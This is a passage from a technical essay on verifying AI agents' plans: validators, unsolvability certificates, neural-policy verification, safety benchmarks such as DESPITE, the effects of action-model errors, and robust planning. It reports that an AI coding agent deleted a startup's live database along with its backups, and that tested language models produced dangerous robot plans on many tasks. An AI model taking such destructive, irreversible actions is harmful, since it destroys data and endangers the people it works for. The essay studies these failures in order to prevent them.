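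Suppose a language model proposes `delete(paper)`, "delete, then backup" and "backup, then delete" for the disk. Given the safety constraint, the validator rejects the first two and accepts the third, which then has the same guarantee as a classical planner's plan. The proof of that guarantee doesn't depend on who found the plan or how, so it holds for any plan that passes, even one from a language model that is usually wrong.

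Users of classical planners already routinely check plans with independent tools, according to *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017). A modern planner is a large, heavily optimized program, so it is easier to trust a small simulator that checks its plans than all of the planner's code.

Any error in the model carries over to the validator's check. The check applies only to the plan it was run on, so an agent that changes its plan partway through needs a new check from the state it has reached.

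A learned component can also work inside a planner. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, had language models write Python programs, one per domain, that help solve any problem in that domain. Some of these programs are *heuristics*, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. The planner repeatedly picks the state with the lowest estimate and generates its successors. A poor estimate slows the search, but it cannot produce an unsound plan, because the planner itself computes every successor with the update rule.

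A heuristic can do harm in one way, by wrongly giving a state an estimate of infinity, which means that the goal is unreachable from that state. A search that acted on this estimate would discard the state, and possibly the only route to the goal with it. Chen and colleagues therefore replace infinity with a large finite number. They prove that the resulting search is sound, and complete if the number of states is finite.

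Other programs are *policies*, which return an action for each state. If a program crashes or returns an inapplicable action, the surrounding code picks a random applicable action instead. Any run that reaches the goal is therefore a sound plan, but a run may continue forever without reaching it. On the competition benchmarks, the resulting planner solved more problems than the classical planners within the same time and memory limits.

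A policy limited to applicable actions can still do harm, since `delete(paper)` is applicable in the original disk model. But regression added a precondition to `delete(f)` that f has a backup. In that compiled model, a policy limited to applicable actions will satisfy the constraint in every state it passes through, even if it never reaches the goal. Shields, which remove unsafe actions from a policy's choices, build on this idea.

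### Proving that no plan exists

A validator can reject a hundred of a language model's plans without showing that the task is impossible. Classical planners had a similar problem for a long time, because no tool could check a planner's report that a task had no solution.

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, describe a certificate that another program can check. It is a set S of states with three properties:

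1. The initial state is in S.
2. No goal state is in S.
3. No action leads from a state in S to a state outside S.

A planning task is unsolvable if there is a set of states S that includes the start state but no goal state, and that no action leads out of. Every plan then stays in S and never reaches the goal. Every unsolvable task has such a set, namely the states reachable from the start. In Sokoban, for example, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box against an outer wall can move along the wall but never away from it. If the box's target is elsewhere, the set of all states with the box at that wall is a certificate of unsolvability.

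In the disk example, the compiled model has the tape drive offline, and the agent can also compress and uncompress files. S is the set of all states in which every file exists, no file has a backup and the drive is offline. The initial state is in S, but no goal state is in S because the goal requires a file to be gone. In S, `backup(f)` is not applicable because it needs the drive, and `delete(f)` is not applicable because it needs a backup. Compressing or uncompressing a file affects none of the three conditions. With twenty files, S contains 2²⁰ states (about a million), one for each combination of compressed files. The checker tests one short formula against each action and never lists these states.

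This works well when S has a compact description. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) point out in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that a certificate can be exponentially long in the worst case. A plan, by contrast, is usually short and serves as its own certificate. Eriksson and colleagues extended the planner Fast Downward to write certificates and tested it with two standard heuristics. With one, the planner found 212 tasks unsolvable and wrote certificates for 136 of them, of which the checker confirmed 123 within its limits. With the other, the planner found 223 tasks unsolvable and wrote 191 certificates, of which the checker confirmed 155. Every certificate the checker finished checking was valid.

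Planners can also prove that a plan is optimal, meaning that no other plan has a lower cost. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes a planner that outputs such a proof with its plan, and an existing proof checker can verify it. These proofs could help avoid side effects, because the compilation by Klassen and colleagues turns side effects into costs. A proof of optimality would then show that no plan for the task does less of the listed damage.

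These checks work whether or not a classical planner wrote the certificate. If a language model's answer is that a task is impossible, the model could also propose a formula for S. A formula that passed all three tests would prove the task impossible.

### Covering every state a policy may meet

A plan fixes its actions in advance, whereas a policy selects each action based on the agent's current state. This lets a policy respond to varying outcomes, for example by repeating a backup that failed. But checking one run of a policy does not show that the next run is safe, because the next run may pass through different states. A safety proof must show that the policy never reaches an unsafe state from any permitted starting state, whatever the outcomes of its actions.

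In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) prove safety guarantees for small neural networks that choose actions. Their method groups states so that the proof doesn't have to check each one separately.

Suppose the disk agent works through a queue of five files. Let b be the number it has backed up so far and d the number it has deleted, both in the order of the queue. A file is lost if d > b. A neural network takes b and d as input and gives a score to `backup` and to `delete`, and the agent takes the action with the higher score. A backup may fail, which leaves b unchanged. The verification goes as follows:

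1. Choose some conditions, called *predicates*, that divide the states into groups. Here one predicate, b ≥ d, gives two groups: *fine*, where it is true, and *lost*, where it is false.
2. For each action, ask whether the policy could take it in some state of one group and end up in another. For `delete`, which adds one to d, the question is whether there are values with b ≥ d and b < d + 1 for which the network prefers `delete`. The two inequalities leave only the cases where b = d.
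3. Give this question to a constraint solver. Each neuron becomes a constraint, which for the common ReLU type is that the output equals the larger of the input and zero.
4. Starting from the groups that contain start states, follow all the transitions found. If they lead to no group with an unsafe state in it, the policy is safe.

If the network never prefers `delete` when b = d, the solver finds no solution, and no transition leads from *fine* to *lost*. The policy is then safe for runs of any length, including runs where backups fail. The action model alone is not enough to prove this, because it permits a deletion when b = d.

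The groups and transitions form an *over-approximation*, which includes everything that can happen and perhaps more. The method therefore never classifies an unsafe policy as safe, but it can flag a safe policy as unsafe. For example, the network might select `delete` at b = d = 3 but never reach that state because it always keeps its backups ahead. Adding predicates would separate that state from the ones that do occur.

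Putting the whole network into an exact query for every possible transition was far too slow. Vinzent and colleagues first let b and d take fractional values, so they can use Marabou, a solver for neural networks. If there is no fractional solution, there is no whole-number solution either. If Marabou returns, say, b = 2.5, they split the question into b ≤ 2 and b ≥ 3 and check each case.

The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In block stacking with unreliable moves, the method proved the policies safe from every start state once it had enough predicates. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it proved safety for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of start states. A simple program that lists every reachable state ran out of memory on both problems. On a small racetrack, however, that program finished in under a second, while the method proved nothing until its predicates were so fine that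 each state had its own group.

The researchers chose the predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) adds counterexample-guided refinement, in which the program checks whether an alarm is false and, if so, adds predicates that rule it out. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) lists other requirements of the 2022 method, including full access to the network's weights and a formal model of the task. Statistical model checking needs the formal model but not the weights. It simulates many runs to estimate the probability that a run goes wrong, with an error margin, instead of giving a proof.

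*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that most mature tools check single decisions, for example that a robot never chooses "forward" with an obstacle straight ahead. Such checks are already NP-hard, and they do not guarantee that a whole run is safe, because small errors that are harmless at each step can add up to a collision. For verifying whole runs, the survey names scalability as the main bottleneck and finds no standard benchmarks. It treats verifying transformers, the architecture behind language models, as an open problem, because their attention mechanism breaks the piecewise-linear structure that many solvers use and their behavior depends on a history of varying length.

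DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many to verify in the near future with a method demonstrated on layers of 64 neurons. For language models, the practical option is to check each plan instead.

### Dangers that nobody stated

A validator enforces only the constraints somebody has written down. A language model might avoid other harms unprompted, since its training text contains so much about what is dangerous. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* with DESPITE, a benchmark of 12,279 robot tasks. In one task, a robot must put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can leave the knife on the table or take a few more steps and shut it in a drawer.

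DESPITE represents danger as a conditional effect. Each task has a counter that starts at zero. For example, placing the knife on the table adds to the counter if `child_near(table)` is true. A plan counts as safe if it is sound and the counter is still zero at the end. The disk agent's constraint would fit the same scheme, with `delete(f)` adding to the counter whenever `f` has no backup. A validator can then decide every case without relying on another language model.

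The main test covered 23 models on 1,044 tasks, and the proprietary models were accessed in November 2025. Zhang and colleagues chose those tasks because a panel of seven models had found them difficult, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on the full benchmark. The table gives some of the results in per cent. Its last column shows the percentage of plans that avoid danger, whether or not they are sound. To measure this, the evaluators forced each action's preconditions to be true and checked whether the counter rose.

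| Model | Tasks with a sound plan | Sound plans that are safe | All plans that avoid danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.6 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3 | 56.7 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5 | 41.2 | 52.0 |
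| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 51.4 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5 | 0.0 | 41.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the best planner. It produced dangerous plans on 28.3 per cent of tasks, according to the paper's abstract, and the detailed results support this figure. The main text gives 28.7 per cent, but that includes the 0.4 per cent of tasks for which the model found no sound plan.

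Across the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in sound plans, but only 4.5 points in avoiding danger. The share of tasks completed safely rose by 12 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models complete more tasks safely mainly because they plan better, and hardly at all because they are better at avoiding danger. If the trend continued, an open-source model would need about 200,000 trillion parameters to match GPT-5 at avoiding danger.

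The small slope may partly reflect how avoidance is measured. The evaluation skips actions that do not exist in the task, so a plan made up entirely of invented actions passes. This may be why the smallest Llama scores 41.4 per cent although it can barely plan. The weaker models also look worse when only their sound plans are counted. For DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning, 36.9 per cent of those were safe, compared with 46.4 per cent of all its plans. This gap could also arise because weaker models more often solve tasks involving privacy or social norms, where dangers are harder to spot. Zhang and colleagues read 50 plans and agreed with the automatic verdict each time. Still, because garbled plans can pass, the measure probably makes weak models look more careful than they are and understates the improvement with size.

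Even GPT-5 did worse on social dangers than on physical ones. It safely completed 86.9 per cent of the tasks with physical dangers, but 63.5 per cent of those with social ones, such as a delivery robot interrupting a church service. Adding irrelevant actions to 50 tasks lowered GPT-5-mini's rate of safe plans by 22.9 percentage points, although it still found a sound plan almost every time.

These results do not show that classical planners are safer. Zhang and colleagues told the models that a child was near the table but withheld the rule that makes this dangerous. Nothing in the same input would lead a classical planner to avoid the table. It would probably do worse than the language models, because the safe plan typically takes one more action than the dangerous one and many planners favour short plans. Classical planners produced both the safe and the dangerous reference plans for the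 benchmark. Given the danger rules, a sound planner would return a safe plan or none, and a validator with those rules would catch every dangerous plan in the results table. DESPITE measures how well a model guesses unstated constraints, which classical planners do not attempt, and although 81 per cent is a good score on that task, it is not reliable enough for a robot that handles a knife.

### Training a model to obey stated constraints

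*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies the easier case, in which the model can read the constraints. It adds PDDL3 constraints, such as a limit on how many cars a ferry may carry, to four standard domains and trains small open-source models to satisfy them.

The models first learned to imitate plans that a classical planner, OPTIC, had found and VAL had validated. They then trained on new problems by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on VAL's output. The reward was lowest for plans that VAL could not parse, and rose in turn for plans that broke a safety constraint, plans with an inapplicable action, plans that missed the goal and plans that succeeded. Within the middle categories, the reward was higher the further a plan got before its first error, or the more of the goal it achieved.

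The best model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 2 per cent or less of the test problems in every domain before training. After training, it succeeded on 88 to 100 per cent, depending on the domain, and broke a safety constraint in one plan out of 200. GPT-5 Nano, without this training, succeeded on 18 per cent of the block-stacking problems and 20 per cent of the ferry problems.

There were only 50 test problems per domain, so even a domain with no violations could have a true violation rate of about 6 per cent. All the test problems came from the four domains used in training. When the researchers stated the block-stacking problems in ordinary English instead of PDDL, violations rose from 0 to 8 per cent. As with DESPITE, a low violation rate can also mean that a model is too weak to produce plans that get far enough to violate a constraint. Fan and colleagues note that an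 untrained Mistral model violated constraints in only 2 per cent of cases because most of its plans failed earlier.

GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, solved all 96 of a set of very large problems chosen to strain classical planners, taking about 100 seconds for each. With a limit of five minutes, OPTIC solved 53 and Fast Downward solved 20. So a language model may be a better source of plans than a classical planner for some large problems, provided that something checks the plans.

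Another of their comparisons is less fair to classical planning. In a block-stacking demonstration, a classical planner produced a plan that would make two blocks collide, while the trained model avoided the collision. But the classical planner used PDDL2, which cannot express the constraint against collisions, whereas the model had learned from plans produced by OPTIC, a planner that can read such constraints.

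Fan and colleagues combined their model with SafePilot, a program that checks each plan and prompts the model for another if it finds an error. The trained Qwen3 model then produced an acceptable plan for 97.5 per cent of problems, usually on the first attempt, compared with only 25 per cent for the untrained model. Training made the system deliver a plan far more often, but if the checker is correct, the accepted plans are equally safe in the formal model with or without training.

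## Which guarantees survive each kind of model error

A validator checks a plan against a model that may be wrong, and the consequences depend on the kind of error. One kind can make a plan fail, but the safety constraint still holds. Another makes the planner reject tasks it could have completed, and several can make every conclusion false.

A planner may conclude that a plan can be executed, that it reaches the goal, and that it never breaks the safety constraint. If the search finds no plan, the planner may conclude that no safe plan exists. A conclusion *survives* a kind of error if it stays true whenever the model contains that error and no other. We assume for now that a failed action changes nothing and that the agent then stops.

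### One mistake at a time

*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) describes the repair of a single mistake in an action model by naming the action, the fluent, whether the fluent is a positive or negative precondition or effect, and whether to add or remove it. This covers missing and superfluous preconditions and effects, but not a wrong initial state, changes that other people make, or fluents that the model lacks altogether.

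Suppose the modeler forgot the precondition `tape_online` for `backup(f)`, and the drive is offline. The careful plan, "backup, then delete", fails at its first step and never reaches the goal. But no file is lost, because the agent has passed only through states that the planner checked. A report that no safe plan exists would also still be true. Leaving out a precondition only gives the planner more options, so any safe plan that works in reality would also work in the model.

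An unnecessary precondition has the opposite effect. Suppose the modeler added `tape_online` to `delete(f)`, although deleting a file doesn't involve the tape. Any plan the planner finds will still work as predicted, since it only satisfies an extra condition. But if `notes` already has a backup and the tape drive is offline, the planner will wrongly report that there is no safe plan for deleting `notes`. This mistake is hard to notice because the agent never runs anything that could fail. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) suggests asking a user for a plan that ought to work and running a validator on it. The first step with an unmet precondition shows where the model may be wrong.

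A missing effect can make all four conclusions false. Suppose again that the real backup program overwrites the previous copy, and that the user wants both files gone. The planner returns `backup(paper)`, `delete(paper)`, `backup(notes)`, `delete(notes)`. All four commands succeed and the agent reaches the goal, but the third command destroys the only remaining copy of `paper`. If the program also ejects the cartridge after each backup, the second backup fails and the plan stops halfway. The planner can also wrongly report that no safe plan exists. Suppose the model contains an action `restart_drive` but omits that it brings the drive online. If the drive is offline, the planner will report that the task is impossible, even though restarting the drive would make it possible.

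A failure similar to the overwritten tape occurred in April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that one call to the cloud provider Railway erased a storage volume along with the backups stored on it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* quotes the command, which is named `volumeDelete` and takes only the volume's identifier as an argument. A modeler could easily have listed the loss of the live data as the command's only effect, and a planner could then have proved that the backups would remain. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway later recovered the data and applied its 48-hour delay on deletions more broadly.

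Missing preconditions usually come to light when an action fails, but missing effects may go unnoticed. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens to language models planning cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen. It calls a failure *immediate* if an unmet precondition blocks an action, and *latent* if every action goes through but the damage appears later, as when a robot slices raw chicken and then chops salad on the same board. Six models each planned 100 tasks. A program that checked only preconditions would have accepted 26 of GPT-5.4's plans, but the published totals imply that 13 of those contained a latent failure. The corresponding figures were 17 of 34 for Gemini 3 Flash and 4 of 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

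A wrong initial state can also make each conclusion false. If the model lists `paper` as backed up when it isn't, the planner may choose `delete(paper)` alone, which succeeds and destroys the file. If the model lists the drive as online when it is offline, the backup fails. If it lists the drive as offline when it is online, the planner may report that no safe plan exists when one does. *ViPlan* (2025) describes errors in both directions in a system where a vision-language model judges from images whether preconditions hold. When it wrongly judged a precondition false, the planner could not use an action it needed and reached a dead end. When it wrongly judged one true, the planner attempted an invalid action, sometimes repeatedly, because the judgment did not change after the failure.

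Changes by other people are just as damaging. A colleague may switch off the drive before the backup, or reuse the tape between the backup and the deletion, so that the deletion destroys the last copy. They may also switch the drive on after the planner has reported that the task is impossible.

Finally, suppose the tape has a write-protect tab and the model has no fluent for it. Two situations that are identical in the model then lead to different results, so no choice of preconditions and effects in the model's language is correct. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher's repairs cannot fix this because they add no new predicates. If the backup program reports an error when the tape is protected, the missing fluent acts like a missing precondition, and the agent stops before doing any harm. If the program reports success without writing anything, the agent deletes `paper` with no copy on the tape.

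| Error in the model | Plan can be executed | Goal is reached | Constraint is never broken | "No safe plan exists" is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | may fail | may fail | survives, if the agent stops at a failure | survives |
| Superfluous precondition | survives | survives | survives | may fail |
| Missing effect | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Wrong initial state | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
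| Change made by someone else | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Fluent the model does not contain | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

An invented effect affects the same guarantees as a missing one. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), which examines action models written by language models, warns that additional predicates can over-constrain planning and block valid actions. That is true of an extra precondition, but the paper's example is an extra effect, in which cleaning something with a scrub brush also removes the stains from the brush. This error could just as easily lead a planner to rely on the brush being clean when it is still dirty.

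The guarantees in the row for missing effects are stronger in one special case, when the preconditions, the goal and the constraint only require fluents to be true, never false. If the modeler has left out only effects that make fluents true, every fluent that is true in the modeled state is also true in the real one, so the plan still works and the constraint holds. If the modeler has left out only effects that make fluents false, such as the overwriting of a copy, every fluent that is true in the real state is also true in the modeled one. Any plan that is safe in reality is then also safe in the model, so a report that no safe plan exists is still true. The disk agent's goal is that a file be absent, so it would need rewording with a new fluent such as `removed(f)` before this applied.

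Testing a planning model on example plans does not reveal every error. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher tested repair methods on 12 standard domains with randomly inserted errors. Some test plans had to work, and others had to fail at a particular step. A symbolic program that searches for the smallest repair passed every test by construction, but its repairs included only 41 per cent of the true corrections on average. Many wrong models fit the same tests, and the smallest repair often produces one of them. GLM 5.2, the best language model overall, used only the faulty planning model and the meanings of the names in it. It found 83 per cent of the corrections, but its repaired models passed only 82 per cent of the tests.

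### When a proof about the model holds in the world

The rows for preconditions follow from a general principle. R is the set of real *transitions*, each consisting of a state, an action and a possible next state, and M is the set of transitions in the model. A *run* is a chain of transitions from the initial state, which we assume is correct. The model is an over-approximation if R ⊆ M, and an *under-approximation* if M ⊆ R, meaning that every transition in it can really happen. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) calls over-approximations "complete" and under-approximations "sound", which are easy to confuse with complete planners and sound plans.

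If R ⊆ M and no run of the model reaches a bad state, then no real run reaches one. If M ⊆ R and some run of the model reaches the goal, then some real run reaches it.

Each transition in a real run is in R and therefore in M, so every real run is also a run of the model. If a real run reached a bad state, so would a run of the model, which contradicts the assumption. This proves the claim about bad states, and the same argument with M and R exchanged proves the claim about the goal.

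The two claims differ because safety concerns every run. *Safety Model Checking with Complementary Approximations* (2016), for instance, defines a system as safe if the required property holds in all its reachable states. A claim about every run stays true when runs are removed, whereas a claim that a certain kind of run exists stays true when runs are added. "No safe plan exists" is also a claim about every run, that each one misses the goal or breaks the constraint, so it carries over from an over-approximation to the real system.

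An over-approximation does not prove that the goal is reachable. For example, when the drive is offline, the disk model without the precondition `tape_online` contains a run to the goal that does not exist in reality. Nor does an under-approximation prove that a plan is safe. Suppose the real backup program usually works but sometimes writes nothing and reports success. A model in which it always works contains only real transitions and correctly shows that the careful plan can reach the goal, but it omits the outcome in which the deletion destroys the only copy.

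If the agent ignores failures, a missing precondition can break the constraint for the same reason. The failed backup is then a real transition that changes nothing, and the plan continues from there. The model lacks this transition, so it is no longer an over-approximation.

A superfluous precondition doesn't put safety at risk, even though it makes the model an under-approximation, because the disk agent's actions are deterministic. Each action has only one possible result in a given state, so if the model permits the action and contains only real transitions, it must predict that result. The plan therefore has exactly one run, which is the same in the model and in the world. So the plan can be executed, reaches the goal and keeps the constraint.

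This is why a safe action model needs to agree with reality only where it permits an action. Write M(s, a) for the set of possible results of action a in state s according to the model, and R(s, a) for the real set. The condition is

if M(s, a) is not empty, then M(s, a) = R(s, a)

When the agent follows a plan from the model, the outcomes the model allows are then exactly those that can happen, so the model is both an over-approximation and an under-approximation with respect to that plan. If an action has several possible results, the condition requires the model to include all of them.

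Even when the condition holds, the conclusion that no safe plan exists may be wrong, because the model may forbid actions that are actually possible. Aineto and Scala point out that a model that permits no action at all satisfies the condition trivially. The condition also protects only agents that take only the actions the model permits. If a neural policy deletes a file in a state where the model wrongly forbids deletion, the real command still works, and no proof about the model covers what follows.

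An over-approximation is harder to write than an under-approximation. If a modeler does not know whether a backup overwrites the previous copy, an over-approximation has to include both outcomes, but an ordinary action description allows only one. Aineto and Scala therefore give actions in such models several possible effects and alternative preconditions.

### The price of caution

For safety, a modeler who is unsure which outcomes are possible should include too many rather than too few. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes this in its definition of a guaranteed safe system, whose world model should cover every future effect relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, conservatively over-approximate those effects.

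Taken far enough, this approach rules out every useful plan. Suppose the modeler worries that a colleague might reuse the tape, and adds an event `erase_copy(f)` that can happen at any time. After `delete(paper)`, this event would leave `paper` with neither an original nor a copy, so the planner can no longer prove the careful plan safe. Making ten copies doesn't help, because the event could happen ten times. The planner can now prove a plan safe only if it deletes nothing, and such a plan frees no disk space. In the extreme case, the model allows every action to lead to any state. This model is an over-approximation whatever the world is like, but the planner can't use it to prove that any action is safe.

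*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives a milder example. A water tank holds 100 liters and must not overflow. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 liters per second, while between 0 and 1 liter flows out, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. In the worst case the level rises by 6 liters in that time, so the controller forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. It does so even though the level wouldn't rise at all if inflow and outflow were both 1 liter per second, because the model also allows the worst case.

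A task may still be possible when a cautious model leaves no plan that is safe under every outcome. To prove it impossible, the planner must show that no run reaches the goal safely even if every uncertain outcome turns out well. In the disk model with `erase_copy(f)`, such a run exists, since the colleague may never touch the tape. The agent may be right to refuse the task, but it should report that it cannot prove any plan safe, so that the user can supply a missing fact.

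For example, the user might know that colleagues reuse tapes only on Sundays, or that they never erase more than one tape. The planner could then finish before Sunday or copy `paper` to two tapes, and prove the plan safe. Each such fact removes outcomes from the model, so if the fact is false, the model may omit something that can happen. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a controller built by their method can break its safety specification only after the world has behaved in a way that the model excluded. Modelers who can list what they are unsure about can also score a plan by the share of possible models in which it works. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) defines this score.

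### How errors add up over a long plan

Even a small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long plan. Suppose that each of a model's predictions is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that fifty predictions in a row are all right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60 per cent. At 69 steps it falls below half. For plans of 1,000 steps, like the longest ones that Corrêa and colleagues obtained from language models, it is about 1 in 23,000.

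Independence is a strong assumption, but the *union bound* does without it. If E₁, …, Eₙ are the events that the individual predictions are wrong, then

P(E₁ or … or Eₙ) ≤ P(E₁) + … + P(Eₙ)

because the sum counts a case with two errors twice, and so can be too large but never too small. For fifty steps the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, so all the predictions are right with probability at least 50 per cent, however the errors depend on one another. The true figure is exactly 50 per cent if no two errors ever occur together, and 99 per cent if they always do. To guarantee 99 per cent over fifty steps by this method, each prediction may be wrong with probability at most 0.0002. Over 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.01, the bound is 10, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

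If all the predictions are right, the constraint holds, so the union bound also limits the probability of breaking it. The actual probability may be much smaller, since many wrong predictions don't affect whether the constraint holds.

Errors in an action model tend to occur together because the agent reuses the same action descriptions. For example, a fifty-step plan that backs up and deletes 25 files uses only two descriptions. If each is correct in all situations with probability 0.99, and the initial state is right, then by the union bound the whole plan has at least a 98 per cent chance of working as predicted. So for a hand-written model, the number of different actions in a plan may matter more than the number of steps.

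A backup provides less protection if it can fail together with the original. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, then both fail at a rate of at most 1/n². For example, two independent copies of a database, each with a 1 per cent chance of loss, would both be lost with probability 1 in 10,000. But PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as the live data, so deleting the volume destroyed both.

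All these calculations require the error rate for the plan the agent will execute, which may be much higher than the model's average. Suppose a model describes 200 ways to free disk space and gets 199 of them right, but wrongly describes the last as freeing the space in one step without losing anything. The descriptions are 99.5 per cent accurate, but a planner that favors short plans will pick the misdescribed one whenever all the others take more steps. So an error rate measured on randomly chosen actions may not apply to the actions a planner chooses.

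### When the model is right and the constraint is not

An agent can also do harm when its model is perfect. When the disk agent moves a confidential letter to a tape that the whole department can read, all the planner's conclusions are true, but the constraint doesn't cover confidentiality. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it is difficult to avoid a substantial gap between a specification and its author's intent.

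A modeler might respond by adding a fluent `readable_by_department(f)` and listing it as an effect of `backup(f)`. The planner would then correctly predict that the department will be able to read the letter, but it would still choose the same plan because nothing forbids that outcome. The modeler would also have to write a confidentiality constraint, which the new fluent makes possible.

Correcting the model can even make the outcome worse. Suppose the model includes an unnecessary precondition that `backup(f)` works only for files without a password, and the letter has a password. The agent leaves the letter alone, because it cannot plan a backup and may not delete a file that has not been backed up. Once someone removes the precondition, the planner finds a plan that puts the letter on the shared tape.

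After an accident, an investigator can narrow down the cause by comparing the states that the planner predicted with those that occurred. If any fluent in the model differs between them, there was an error in the model, the assumed initial state or the execution. If all the fluents match, either the model had no fluent for the harm, or it had one but no constraint ruled the harm out.

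## Planning when parts of the model are known to be uncertain

A modeler who does not know whether the backup program overwrites the previous copy can at least record that uncertainty, using a notation from *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*. Besides its ordinary preconditions and effects, an action can have *possible preconditions*, which it may or may not need, and *possible effects*, which it may or may not have. In one example, a robot's gripper may have a fault that stops it from lifting heavy balls, and the gripper may be dirty. The action `pick-up` therefore has the possible precondition that the ball is light and the possible effect that the ball becomes dirty. An action model with such entries is called an *incomplete domain model*.

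### Eight models from three doubts

Settling every doubt one way or the other gives a complete model. K doubts give 2ᴷ complete models, and the method assumes that one of them is the real model. The modeler gives each doubt a weight, the probability that the possible precondition or effect is real, with 1/2 as the default. The method treats the doubts as independent, so multiplying the weights gives the probability of each complete model. The *robustness* of a plan π is the total probability of the models in which it succeeds:

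R(π) = Σ Pr(D), summed over every complete model D in which π reaches the goal

If an action's preconditions do not hold, the action changes nothing and the plan continues. Without this rule, adding a second way to achieve something could never rescue a plan after the first failed.

The paper's worked example has three fluents, p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the plan "a₁, then a₂". At the start only p₂ is true, and the goal is p₃. Action a₁ makes p₂ and p₃ true but may require p₁, which is false at the start. Action a₂ requires p₂, may make p₃ true and may make p₁ false. Each of these three uncertain features may or may not be real, which gives eight possible models. Whether a₂ makes p₁ false doesn't affect whether the plan reaches the goal, so the models form four pairs with the same outcome within each pair.

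| a₁ needs p₁ | a₂ makes p₃ true | Goal | Probability, equal weights | Probability if a₁ needs p₁ with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | reached by a₂ | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| yes | no | missed | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| no | yes | reached by a₁ | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| no | no | reached by a₁ | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The plan's robustness is 0.75 with equal weights and 0.55 with the higher weight. If a failed action ended the plan, only the last two rows would count as successes, and robustness would fall to 0.5 and 0.1, respectively.

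*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) treats a plan as failed if any action fails. Its planner, DeFault, looks for *diagnoses*, the smallest combinations of doubts that would make a plan fail. In one example, five doubts give 32 possible models, and a three-step plan fails in 26 of them. Three diagnoses cover all 26: the first action has an extra precondition, the first action destroys something the second needs, or the second action destroys something the third turns out to need. DeFault worked best when it compared plans by their diagnoses instead of counting models. A list of diagnoses is also more useful to a modeler than a probability, because it shows which doubts are worth settling.

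### Turning doubts about actions into doubts about the start

To find a robust plan, a compiler can move all the uncertainty into the initial state. For each uncertain part of the model, it adds a fluent, such as `overwrites`, that the agent cannot observe and no action changes. The action `backup(f)` then gets two conditional effects, one that destroys the previous copy if `overwrites` is true and one that keeps it if `overwrites` is false. An action with k uncertain parts needs 2ᵏ conditional effects, one for each combination of their fluents' values. The weights become a probability distribution over initial states.

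The task is now to find a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with probability at least ρ, without observing anything along the way. This is *conformant probabilistic planning*, for which planners already existed. A plan has robustness of at least ρ exactly when its compiled version solves this problem, so trying increasing values of ρ finds the most robust plan.

A hidden fluent keeps its value throughout the plan, so repeating a failed action does not help. In the paper's logistics experiment, robots have to load heavy containers, and for each manufacturer there is a 0.7 probability that none of its robots can do so. A plan that uses robots from k manufacturers therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or about 0.83 with five manufacturers. Raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 actions to 66 and the planning time from about four minutes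 to nine. The planner used all five manufacturers to reach 0.4, although three would have been enough according to the paper. By the paper's own formula, two would be enough, since 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

In another domain, with five doubts about satellite cameras, the planner found no plan with a robustness of 0.7 within 15 minutes, although a plan with a robustness of 0.7075 existed. The 2011 version of the paper also reports that planning was hard when a program inserted doubts at random, because there were fewer ways to make a plan more robust.

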